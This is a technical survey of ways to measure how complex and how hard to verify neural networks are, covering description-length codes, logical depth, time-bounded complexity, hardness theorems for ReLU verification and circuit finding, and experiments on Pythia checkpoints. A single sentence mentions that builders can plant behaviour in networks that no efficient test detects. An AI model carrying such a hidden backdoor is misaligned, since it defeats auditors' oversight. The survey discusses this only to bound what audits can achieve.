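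Two-part codes long made neural networks look extremely complex. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares several codes for the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which fall into ten classes. The receiver already has the images. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

| Code | Bits to transmit the labels, including the model |
|---|---|
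| No model | 166,000 |
| All weights at 32 bits, then labels | more than 428 million |
| Compressed weights, then labels | more than 14 million |
| 2,900 adjustable numbers at 32 bits, then labels | more than 92,800 |
| Variational code | 89,000 |
| Prequential code | 45,300 |

The three "more than" figures cover only the model. The count of 2,900 numbers is an intrinsic dimension for training from scratch, and that network reached only 70% accuracy. The variational code transmits a probability distribution for each weight instead of an exact value, so weights that the data leave uncertain take fewer bits to transmit.

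A prequential code transmits the training labels without transmitting the network's weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first label using the network's prediction, the receiver decodes it, and both train on it in the same way. They repeat this for every label and finish with the same trained network. As *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) notes, the exact version requires retraining from scratch for each new label, so in practice researchers send the labels in blocks.

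Suppose four blocks of 1,000 labels take 3.3, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5 bits per label to encode as the network improves, for a total of 6,100 bits. If the final network would have needed 0.4 bits per label, or 1,600 bits in all, the remaining 4,500 bits estimate how much the network learned. On a graph of the loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level. The calculation does not use the parameter count.

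This estimate needs the training history, so someone who has only the finished weights cannot compute it. It also depends on how quickly the network learned, so two training procedures that led to the same weights could give different description lengths. In Blier and Ollivier's best CIFAR-10 run, the code length per label fell below 3.3 bits after about 1,000 images, but the network took 5,000 images to make up for its poor early predictions.

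Finzi and colleagues add that the subtraction is not rigorous, because the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound. They also use a stricter method, requential coding, which trains a student network on samples generated by successive versions of a teacher network. Each sample takes fewer bits to specify when the student's and teacher's predictions agree more closely. The total number of bits is a valid description length for the student. It is typically several times smaller than the prequential estimate and ranks datasets similarly, but takes two to ten times as long to compute.

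### A theorem for singular models

For models in which every weight matters and no two settings compute the same thing, classical theory puts the cost of describing the model at (d/2) log n, where d is the number of weights and n the number of data items. Urdshals and colleagues extended this result to singular models such as neural networks. They assume that the sender and receiver share an architecture, that the items are independent draws from a distribution q, and that some setting of the weights reproduces q exactly. Redundancy, Rₙ, is the length of a two-part code minus the length needed by a sender and receiver who both already know q. Their theorem states that some two-part code achieves

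Rₙ = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

Here λ is the learning coefficient of q, which is the lowest LLC among the weight settings that reproduce q, and m is its multiplicity. O(1) is a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. With 1,000 weights and a million items, the classical leading term is 500 × log₂ 1,000,000, or about 9,970 bits. If λ is 100 and m is 1, the leading term is only about 1,990 bits.

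To build the code, Urdshals and colleagues choose a finite set of distributions such that every distribution the architecture can produce lies within ε of one of them. Each distribution in the set gets a codeword of length log(W/V(ε)), where W is the total volume of weight space and V(ε) is the volume of settings within ε of that distribution. Distributions that take up more weight space get shorter codewords. A larger ε shortens the codewords but lengthens the encoded data by up to about nε, so Urdshals and colleagues set ε to a constant divided by n. By the volume law V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1), −log V(ε) is then approximately λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant.

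The same volume law gives the number of bits per weight needed at a given loss tolerance. Rounding each of d weights to a grid with spacing h divides weight space into cells of volume h^d. If a cell around the trained weights is to fit inside the region where the loss rises by at most ε, its volume cannot exceed V(ε). Setting the two volumes equal and taking logarithms gives, for b = log₂(1/h) bits per weight,

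b ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

where λ is now the LLC of the particular network. The approximation leaves out a constant and a smaller term in log log(1/ε), both divided by d. For the model with 7 billion weights and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives 3.3 bits per weight, or 2.9 GB, if λ has its maximum value of d/2. If λ is d/10, it gives 0.66 bits per weight, or about 0.6 GB.

Urdshals and colleagues rightly present this second argument as less formal than the theorem, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still not fit inside the acceptable region. For the loss w₁², again with two weights between −1 and 1, the acceptable strip at ε = 0.0001 is 0.02 wide and 2 long. A square cell of side 0.2 has the same area, but rounding can then change w₁ by 0.1 and raise the loss by 0.01, which is 100 times the tolerance. The right code uses log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits for w₁ and none for w₂. The formula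 gives 3.3 bits for each, so the total is correct but the bits are wrongly divided between the weights. Rounding all weights equally can therefore take more bits than λ implies.

The theorem also has limits as a basis for comparing networks. Its codewords are short for whatever the shared architecture can express in many ways, so networks with different architectures have different codes. The O(1) remainder may not be small for a real dataset, and the theorem requires that the model can reproduce the data's distribution exactly, which is unlikely for human text.

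### The self-play objection

AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself, without records of human games. Finzi and colleagues point out that its network has tens of millions of parameters, while the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and a short program can carry out the training. The rules, the training program and a random seed determine the weights. If the network has 20 million weights of 16 bits each, storing them takes 320 million bits. If the rules, program and seed take up 100 kilobytes, they describe the same weights in 800,000 bits.

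The main objection to using description length as a guide to difficulty is that a network can have a short description and still be hard to understand. In this example, the network's Kolmogorov complexity is at most 800,000 bits, but knowing the training program does not help anyone see why the network rates one move above another. Training for a million steps instead of a thousand adds only about 10 bits to the bound, because the only change to the program is a larger step count. The untrained network, a weak player and a superhuman one would all have nearly the same bound.

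In practice, the program has to reproduce every rounding error, and if the run is spread over many machines, the description may also need to record the order in which their results arrived. A deterministic run avoids the second problem, and neither affects the principle.

The argument is weaker for a language model trained on human text, because the description would have to include the training data. A trillion tokens take up several terabytes, so a description that reruns the training would be far longer than the 14 GB of weights in the earlier example. The argument applies again to whatever a model learns later from games, simulated environments or other data that a short program can generate.

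An object that needs a long description can still have properties that are easy to check. A table with a million random entries has no short description, but one pass through it is enough to check that no entry exceeds a given value.

### Logical depth

In 1988 Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, a measure of the computing time needed to produce an object from a short description. The logical depth of a string x at significance level s is the shortest running time of any program that prints x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest program that does so. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because a program that contains the string is about as short as any that prints it and runs fast. Without the significance level, the definition would depend entirely on the shortest program, which might be only one bit shorter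 than a much faster one.

A self-play network looks deep by this definition because its only known short description takes thousands of hours to run on specialised chips, but there may be a faster program of similar length. As the course site Complexity Explorer explains, measuring depth requires finding the shortest programs and then the fastest among them, which involves the same problem as computing K. Training time is an upper bound on depth only if the training program is within s bits of the shortest program, which nobody can generally establish.

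Bennett also proved a slow growth law. As *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) summarises it, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. In a blog post, Jukic uses logical depth to suggest that fully interpreting a network would take at least as much computing as training it, but describes such applications as very loose. The slow growth law does not support this suggestion, because it limits how quickly a process can create a deep object from a shallow one, and an interpreter starts with weights that are already trained.

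A deep object can be easy to use. If a slow calculation with no shortcut fills a large table from a short seed, the table is deep, but reading an entry is as easy as in any other table.

### Limits on running time

Another response is to count only programs that stay within set limits on time and memory. Shaw and colleagues define a version of Kolmogorov complexity this way. It is computable in principle, because programs that run too long can be ignored, and it falls towards the unlimited value, up to a constant, as the limits grow. But computing it by trying every program is infeasible in practice, since there are 2^870 strings of just 870 bits.

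Shaw and colleagues prove that some description-length objectives for transformers approach the best possible compression, up to a constant, as the models' resources increase. The proof builds a transformer that acts as an interpreter and reads its program from extra tokens placed before the input. They also tested a trainable objective with this guarantee on parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Encoded under that objective, a transformer with hand-built weights took about 870 bits and was also correct on test data unlike the training examples. A transformer trained from random weights took about 2.8 million bits and got only 60% of that test data right, although it fit its training examples perfectly. The result shows that ordinary training can miss a far simpler solution even when the objective rewards simplicity. It does not show that the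 trained network has a hidden 870-bit description, because the two networks compute different functions.

Finzi and colleagues apply a time limit to data. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to a dataset X, and generate samples like it, within time T, they choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length and the second term is the average cost of encoding the data with it. They call the length of the best program the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining cost its time-bounded entropy. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity, because an observer with limited time can do no better than treat it as random. With unlimited time, the seed and generator would give a much shorter total.

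Finzi and colleagues showed how the limit on computing time affects description length in experiments with cellular automata (rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule). They trained transformers to predict a row many steps ahead under rule 54. When the limit was low, the best models predicted the final row directly, and their estimated description length grew with the limit as they learned more of the patterns. Above a certain limit, a model that wrote out intermediate rows did better, and the description length dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think this model had probably learned the simple rule and applied it repeatedly. They expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data.

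Epiplexity is defined for a dataset and a time limit, but the same idea can be applied to a single network by finding the shortest program that reproduces its outputs within time T. If T is too short to repeat the self-play training, the 100-kilobyte program no longer qualifies, and the shortest remaining program may have to contain much of what is in the weights. A time limit can therefore answer the self-play objection, but only if it is shorter than the training time. With a long enough limit, the 100-kilobyte program can train the network and then run it, so it qualifies again.

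For an audit, a time limit below the computation used in training is reasonable, since auditors usually have much less computing power than the developer. But changing the limit may change which of two networks ranks as more complex. A time limit also doesn't provide useful lower bounds. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), Finzi and colleagues prove only that there are data whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of their length. For data of a trillion bits, that logarithm is about 40.

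Even if time-bounded description length could be computed exactly, it would measure how much there is to describe in a network, not how hard it is to verify claims about the network's behavior. For example, a network built to carry out a standard cipher, with a key and a message as inputs, is simple by Kolmogorov complexity, logical depth and time-bounded length. A short program can quickly compute the same function, and another can quickly write out the weights. But proving that no key turns a given message into a given output could be as hard as breaking the cipher.

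## Theorems on how hard networks are to verify and explain

The cipher network is simple to describe but may be very hard to verify. Complexity theory provides theorems of this kind about whole families of networks. They concern how an algorithm's running time grows with the size N of the problem (here a network together with a property or a question), measured on the hardest problem of each size. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in N, such as N³.

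### From logic formulas to networks

The standard hard problem is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause of a formula true, for example

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

3-SAT is in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that anyone can check efficiently. It is also NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that no such algorithm exists, which is written P ≠ NP. The question was still open in December 2026, when Lance Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

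Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a property of a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a list of which ReLUs are on can serve as the certificate. With that on-off pattern fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can efficiently find a counterexample with that pattern if one exists. The complementary problem, proving that no counterexample exists, is coNP-complete and has an efficient algorithm only if P = NP.

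Translating formulas into networks shows that the problem is as hard as 3-SAT. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a compact translation that needs one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. The network's inputs a, b and c range from 0 to 1, with 1 standing for true, and "not a" has the value 1 − a. For each clause, three ReLUs each compute max(0, value − 1/2) for one of the three terms and have an outgoing weight of 2/3. The fourth computes max(0, average of the three values − 1/3) and has an outgoing weight of −1.

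If t of a clause's terms are true, the first three ReLUs add t/3 to the output. The fourth subtracts (t − 1)/3, or nothing when t = 0. A true clause therefore adds 1/3 and a false one adds 0. In the example, setting a = 1 and b = c = 0 makes both clauses true and gives an output of 2/3. Setting a = b = 1 and c = 0 makes the second clause false and gives 1/3. Inputs between 0 and 1 can't produce a higher output than inputs of 0 and 1, because Soltanalian proves that rounding each input to the nearer of the two never lowers the output. The property "the output never exceeds ½" is therefore false exactly when the formula has a solution.

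A formula with all eight possible clauses on three variables has no solution, since every assignment makes exactly one clause false. The network built from it has 32 ReLUs and a maximum output of 7/3, so the property "the output never exceeds 5/2" is true. An efficient verifier that worked on every network could solve 3-SAT efficiently, because it could distinguish satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones.

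Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, had already proved hardness for one hidden layer and a single output. Their theorem holds for any set of inputs that contains an open region, however small, so the problem remains hard in the worst case even when a property covers only tiny changes to one image.

### Input dimension and depth

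In these translations the number of inputs grows with the formula. Many networks that need verification have few inputs; the ACAS Xu networks have five. For a fixed number of inputs d, there is an algorithm that is efficient in the formal sense. A network with h hidden layers of n ReLUs each has at most about n^(hd) linear regions, and the algorithm lists them all and solves a linear program in each. For ACAS Xu the bound is 50^30, or about 10^51 regions. That is far fewer than the 2^300 (about 10^90) conceivable on-off patterns of 300 ReLUs, but still too many for any computer to list.

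Moving d out of the exponent of N would help. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in d if an algorithm solves it in time f(d) · N^c, where f can be any function and c does not depend on d. With N = 1,000 and d = 5, a running time of 2^d · N² is 32 million steps, whereas N^d is 10^15.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that verification is not fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the input dimension unless FPT = W[1]. The class W[1] contains Clique, the problem of deciding whether a graph has k nodes that are all connected to one another, such as 300 Facebook users who are all friends. Nobody has found an FPT algorithm for Clique, and finding one would yield an FPT algorithm for every problem in W[1].

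Their translation starts from a graph whose nodes fall into k groups and the question of whether it has a clique with one node from each group. The network has one input per group, so it needs only as many inputs as the clique has nodes. Every node gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum; 1, 2, 4 and 8 would do for four nodes. The output increases by up to 1 for each input that is close to the number of a node in its group, and by up to 1 for each pair of inputs whose sum is close to the sum for two nodes joined by an edge. For k = 3, the inputs 1, 4 and 8 score 3 for the nodes and another 3 if the graph has edges with sums 5, 9 and 12. The maximum output is then 6 if the graph has such a clique and at most 5 if it does not. One hidden layer with three ReLUs per node and three per edge is enough.

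Depth makes verification harder still. With h hidden layers, it is W[h]-hard in the input dimension, where W[1], W[2] and so on are complexity classes, each of which theorists believe to be strictly larger than the one before. If the number of layers can grow, deciding whether a network ever has a positive output is NP-hard even with one input variable. Depth alone can multiply the linear pieces, as it does for the tent function.

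The difficulty also depends on the question and the architecture. A layer is injective if no two inputs give the same output, which matters for running a network backwards. Deciding this for one ReLU layer is coNP-complete, but the 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues gives an algorithm whose running time is (d + 1)^d times a polynomial, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable. According to the 2026 paper, this tractability is lost with a second hidden layer. Froese and colleagues also showed that the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output can change with the input, is hard to compute in general, but that one version of it can be computed in polynomial time for networks built so that the output is a convex function of the input.

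These theorems tie difficulty to input dimension and depth. Like the parameter count, both depend only on the architecture, so training cannot change them.

### Random noise on the weights

The hard networks in these proofs have carefully chosen weights, so their difficulty might depend on exact coincidences that trained weights would never show. The simplex method for linear programming is a precedent. It can take exponential time on contrived problems, but Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved that it runs in polynomial time on average once small random noise is added to the numbers.

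Soltanalian shows that verification has no such guarantee. An adversary chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1, and every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^−11 (about 0.0005). No exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every network the adversary might choose, unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve efficiently with a small chance of error.

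The plain translation from 3-SAT is not enough to prove this, because it guarantees a difference of only 1/3 in maximum output between formulas with and without a solution, and the combined noise on thousands of weights could exceed that. Soltanalian instead uses a theorem of Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas with a solution from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least 10% of the clauses false. With 1,000 clauses, the maximum output is then either 333.3 or at most 300, so a threshold halfway between has a margin of 16.7 on each side. The noise moves the output by at most about 9 on average. The margin and this bound on the average noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, and the chance that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8) for m clauses.

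In the theorem, the adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, or that noise never helps a particular verifier.

### Explaining a single decision

Pablo Barceló and colleagues asked in 2020 whether complexity theory supports the common view that neural networks are harder to interpret than simpler models. They compared networks with linear models and with decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions in which no path tests the same feature twice. Every feature is either 0 or 1.

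Suppose a linear model approves a loan when 3a + 2b + c is at least 4, and an applicant has a = b = c = 1. Barceló and colleagues studied three queries.

- Minimum change: can changing at most k features reverse the decision? Here changing a is enough, since the score falls to 3.
- Smallest sufficient reason: do some k or fewer features guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? Here a and b do, but no single feature does.
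- Counting completions: if some features are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? With a = 1 fixed, three of the four ways do.

| Query | Decision diagram | Linear model | Multilayer ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

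For a linear model, sorting the features by their effect on the score answers the first two queries. For a network, the class Σ₂ᵖ, which lies above NP, comes in because even confirming a proposed sufficient reason means checking every way of filling in the other features. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions.

Minimum change is therefore harder for networks than for linear models or decision diagrams if P ≠ NP. Sufficient reasons are harder for networks than for decision diagrams only if Σ₂ᵖ is strictly larger than NP, which is a stronger assumption. Exact counting is in the same complexity class for networks and linear models, but a randomised algorithm can efficiently approximate the count for linear models, and none can for networks unless NP = RP (RP is the class of problems with efficient randomised algorithms that never wrongly answer "yes"). Linear models and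 decision diagrams are each easier than the other on one query, so a single interpretability score for each type of model could not represent these results.

### Finding circuits

The three queries concern a network's inputs and outputs. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2025) studied queries about a network's internal parts, including the search for the smallest sufficient circuit. In the local version, the problem is to decide whether some set of at most k units reproduces the network's output on one given input when all the other units are switched off. This is NP-complete. In the global version, the circuit must work on every input, and the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. They also proved that related queries are hard, such as finding a small set of units whose removal changes the output, and ruled out several kinds of efficient approximation.

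A reduction from Clique shows why the local version is hard. Given a graph, the reduction builds a network with one unit per node, all outputting 1 on the given input, followed by one unit per edge that outputs 1 only if both of its node units do. To test for a clique of three nodes, the final unit outputs 1 if at least three edge units do. A sufficient circuit with six hidden units must then consist of three edge units and the three node units they join, which correspond to a clique in the graph. For a clique of k nodes, the threshold is k(k − 1)/2 and the circuit has k + k(k − 1)/2 hidden units.

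This network has two hidden layers however large the graph is, and the circuit's size depends only on k. Fixing both the depth and the circuit size therefore does not make the problem fixed-parameter tractable, unless FPT = W[1]. The network's width does grow with the graph. Limiting both depth and width makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable, but only trivially, because it limits the total number of units and an algorithm can then try every subset. Ten layers of 100 units have 2^1,000 subsets, so this result does not help in practice. Limiting width alone does not limit the number of subsets, because the network can still be deep.

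Weaker requirements can make the search easy. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it is sufficient and contains at least one unit whose removal would make it insufficient. An algorithm can find one for a given input by putting the units in any order and testing circuits made of the first k units. The full set reproduces the output and the empty set does not, so a binary search can find a k where adding the kth unit makes the circuit sufficient. For a million units, this takes about 20 runs of the network. The resulting circuit may be far larger than the smallest sufficient one, so its size is a poor measure of the network's complexity. Circuits found in practice have the same problem.

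### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial running times. For stronger lower bounds, researchers long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^O(n log log n/√log n), times a polynomial. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another algorithm, whose core a Claude model found without human input.

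| Result | Assumption | Since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No efficient verifier, even for one hidden layer | P ≠ NP | unaffected |
| No efficient algorithm for minimum change or the smallest circuit | P ≠ NP | unaffected |
| No efficient exact verifier under weight noise | NP not contained in BPP | unaffected |
| Verification not fixed-parameter tractable in input dimension | FPT ≠ W[1] | unaffected |
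| Smallest circuit not fixed-parameter tractable in depth and circuit size | FPT ≠ W[1] | unaffected |
| No verifier takes N^o(d) time, so listing regions is close to optimal | ETH | support lost |
| No injectivity test for m ReLUs and d inputs takes 2^o(m+d) time | ETH | support lost |

The last two results are now unproven, but they may still be true. Weaker hypotheses can replace ETH in some cases. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. This hypothesis rules out running times such as 2^(L^0.99) for testing whether a formula of length L is satisfiable. The translation used to prove the injectivity bound enlarges a formula only in proportion to its length, so under this hypothesis an injectivity test could not run in 2^((m+d)^0.99) time.

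Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes a hypothesis about finding cliques in k × k grids that is a suitable replacement for the assumption behind the bound on listing regions. It implies that no algorithm finds cliques of size k in time f(k) · n^o(k). Since the verification proof needs only about one input per clique node, the old bound would follow again. But the hypothesis is new and has had little scrutiny.

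The refutation of ETH slightly weakens the case for FPT ≠ W[1], which ETH implies, but gives no reason to reject it. The refutation does disprove a related assumption, FPT ≠ M[1], where M[1] is a class contained in W[1]. As Molter explains, this assumption is equivalent to a version of ETH.

The refutation does not make any verifier faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT also does not automatically give faster algorithms for other problems in NP, because translating them into 3-SAT can greatly increase the number of variables.

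### Families and individual networks

Worst-case theorems show that no algorithm is fast on every member of an infinite family. They cannot show that one particular network is hard to verify, because the answer for a single network and property is either "true" or "false", and a program that prints the correct word is as fast as any program can be. They also cannot rank two given networks. If every outgoing weight in the 32-ReLU network above is set to zero, the output is always zero and verification is trivial, but every bound based on input dimension, width and depth stays the same. These bounds are also the same for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, which only actual solver times can separate.

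The theorems also describe only how running time grows with problem size, so they don't give the time needed for a problem of a particular size. 3-SAT is NP-complete, but a computer can check all of the roughly one million assignments of a 20-variable formula in well under a second. A polynomial running time can still be too long to be useful, as with the 10^51 regions of a five-input network.

Some cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, someone who builds a network can plant behaviour in it that no efficient test can detect.

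## Experiments that measure the same networks in several ways

Worst-case theorems cannot rank two given networks, so ranking them requires measurement. If two complexity measures capture the same property, they should at least agree on whether a network becomes more or less complex as it trains. The Pythia language models are convenient for checking this because the research group EleutherAI trained models of many sizes on the same text in the same order and published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Three groups have since measured Pythia checkpoints in different ways.

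### Quantising the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested their theory's prediction that a network with a higher LLC needs more bits per weight. They quantised each checkpoint by rounding every weight to one of n evenly spaced levels, which takes about log₂ n bits per weight. The critical number of levels is the smallest n that raises the loss by no more than 0.5. A rise of 0.5 cuts the model's typical probability for the correct next token by about 39%, which is a large disturbance, whereas the theory describes very small ones. The team chose 0.5 because the loss curves bend sharply near there. Other tolerances gave similar results.

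The experiment covered models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. Within each model, the critical number of levels rose with the estimated LLC. Straight lines fitted to the points accounted for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98).

That figure covers only a selected part of training. Urdshals and colleagues excluded all checkpoints after step 90,000 because the original training runs looked unstable. They also dropped step 90,000 itself for the 14-million- and 70-million-parameter models, where their rounding algorithm failed. Some of the remaining checkpoints appear in the plots but not in the line fits, and the paper does not list their training steps.

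A more serious problem is that the critical number and the LLC both rise during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will be highly correlated. The paper acknowledges that plots of the critical number against the training step look much like plots against the LLC. The experiment therefore does not show that the LLC predicts compressibility better than the step count does. A stricter test would compare models of the same size trained for the same number of steps on different data.

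The relation was weaker under other ways of compressing or disturbing the weights.

| Method | Result as the estimated LLC rises |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range of levels chosen to minimise the loss | more levels needed; close to linear |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | more levels needed; worse linear fits |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | mostly less compressible; flat late in training for the 6.9-billion model |
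| Noise in proportion to each weight | mostly less noise tolerated |
| Noise of the same size on every weight | no simple relation |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | curves too irregular to compare |

Urdshals and colleagues suspect that uniform noise gave unclear results because the weights change in size during training, so a fixed amount of noise is larger relative to the weights at some checkpoints than at others.

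The LLC estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, which is far too low to take literally. The paper lists this as a known problem. With an LLC of 1,000, the formula for bits per weight would give the 6.9-billion model about a ten-millionth of a bit per weight. The sampler's settings probably explain much of this. It was pulled towards the trained weights with strength γ = 300, and nβ was 30, so on a bowl-shaped loss the estimate mainly counts directions with a curvature above γ/nβ = 10. A direction with a curvature of 0.1 would add 0.005 to the estimate instead of ½. The estimates do not give a model's dimension, but they may still order its checkpoints correctly.

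### Disagreement about the direction of change

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, by Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose, measures the volume of weight space around a trained network in which behaviour stays nearly the same. The method picks random directions from the trained weights and finds how far along each the predictions come to differ from the original network's by an average of 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It then combines these distances into a volume, weighted by the distribution from which the starting weights were drawn, and a smaller volume means a longer description of the network.

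The volume is hard to estimate in high dimensions. In a space of 31 million dimensions, a region 1% wider in every direction has about 10^134,000 times the volume. A few rare, long directions can therefore account for nearly all of the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose improved the estimates by favouring directions that appeared flat based on the optimiser's records, but they say it is still unclear how close the estimates are to the true volume.

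For the 31-million-parameter Pythia model, the estimated chance of drawing an equivalent network at random is one in 10^360,000,000. This equals 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight, which is more than the 32 bits needed to store each weight at full precision. Either the estimated volume is too small or the distribution of starting weights gives an inefficient code for trained ones. As the allowed change in behaviour was reduced, the volume also shrank at the rate expected of a quadratic bowl in all 31 million dimensions. This implies an exponent of about 15 million, whereas LLC estimates for the same family of models are in the hundreds. The two methods measure slightly different quantities, because the first limits changes in the predictions and the second limits changes in the loss. Even so, the gap is too wide to use either exponent as a count of dimensions without further evidence.

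Scherlis and Belrose nevertheless agree with Urdshals and colleagues that complexity increases during training. They found that the local volume fell, rapidly at first and then smoothly, so the network's description became longer.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found the opposite with QuBD, their block-based estimate of Kolmogorov complexity. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the estimate fell during training and kept falling after the loss had levelled off.

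| Measure | Pythia models | During training | Complexity by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated LLC | 14 million to 6.9 billion | rises, though less smoothly in the three smallest | rises |
| Critical number of levels | 14 million to 6.9 billion | rises | rises |
| Local volume | 31 million | falls | rises |
| QuBD | 1 billion | falls | falls |

The four measures track different properties, so their results can differ without conflicting. QuBD scores the weights as they stand, and random starting weights score highest because they contain no visible pattern. The other three measures depend on how precisely the weights have to be specified. Before training, very little precision is needed because almost any random draw behaves as badly as any other. Suppose 1,000 random weights take 16,000 bits to write out. Training might introduce enough pattern to reduce this to 15,000 bits, while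 raising the number of bits needed to preserve the network's behaviour from almost none to 5,000. The network would then have become simpler by the first count and more complex by the second.

### Binary networks

Some of the evidence that training simplifies weights comes from networks whose weights can take only two values. In *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) trained such networks of five sizes, 200 times each, to recognise handwritten digits shrunk to 10×10 pixels. They used the block decomposition method (BDM), the forerunner of QuBD. For each distinct 4×4 block, BDM takes the block's tabulated complexity plus the logarithm of the number of times it occurs, then adds up the results. For comparison, they computed the entropy of the same blocks, which depends only on how often each occurs.

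The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the correlation of each measure with the training loss. A positive correlation means that the measure fell as the loss fell.

| Hidden units | Weights | BDM | Entropy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | 872 | 0.72 to 0.81 | 0.45 to 0.53 | 51.5% |
| 32 and 16 | 3,872 | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.74 | 79.8% |
| 128 and 64 | 21,632 | 0.91 | 0.85 to 0.87 | 89.0% |
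| 32 and 16, random data | 3,872 | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.76 to 0.80 | not applicable |

Sakabe and colleagues conclude that learning compresses the weights, but their control experiment gives reason to doubt this. When the inputs and labels were random, the network could only memorise, yet BDM still fell along with the loss. A fall in BDM therefore does not by itself show that a network has found a general rule. They emphasise that BDM lost its advantage over entropy on the random data, which suggests that BDM responds to some structure that entropy misses. The main experiment could not show whether complexity rises during overfitting, because the analysis left out the last five epochs (passes through the training data) before training stopped.

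The journal version, *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* (2026), covers a wider range of architectures and datasets. It describes BDM's correlations as "generally" stronger than entropy's, while the earlier version described them as "consistently" stronger.

BDM's advantage over entropy also shrinks as networks grow. There are only 65,536 possible 4×4 blocks of binary weights. The smallest network in the table has about 55 blocks, whereas a network with 13.7 million weights has about 850,000, so nearly every possible block occurs and little can vary except how often each one repeats. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues reduced the weights of ordinary networks to their signs and found that BDM did not track learning in networks of 0.6 to 13.7 million weights. The size of the weights after compression with the standard program gzip did not track learning either. QuBD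 did, because it scores several binary digits of each weight instead of only the sign.

However, the fall in QuBD can be small. In one check, a trained network with 86% accuracy had a QuBD about 95.5% as high as that of random weights. Across 100 published image models, most of the reduction was in the leading digits, and the trailing digits looked random. This fits the finding that rounding the weights of five image classifiers to between 4 and 6 bits each reduced their accuracy only a little.

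### Memorisation followed by generalisation

Some networks first memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule, a behaviour called grokking. They give a clearer test, since their complexity should fall when the rule replaces the memorised answers. DeMoss and colleagues studied grokking in small transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 113, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 112. Each operation has 12,769 possible problems, and the networks saw 20% or 30% of them in training.

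One study measured complexity by simplifying a network's weights, without changing the loss by more than a set tolerance, and then compressing them. The compressed size rose while the networks memorised the training examples and fell when they generalised, and this happened at several tolerances. Networks trained without regularisation (a penalty or other restriction that discourages complicated solutions) also memorised the examples, but their complexity stayed high and they never generalised.

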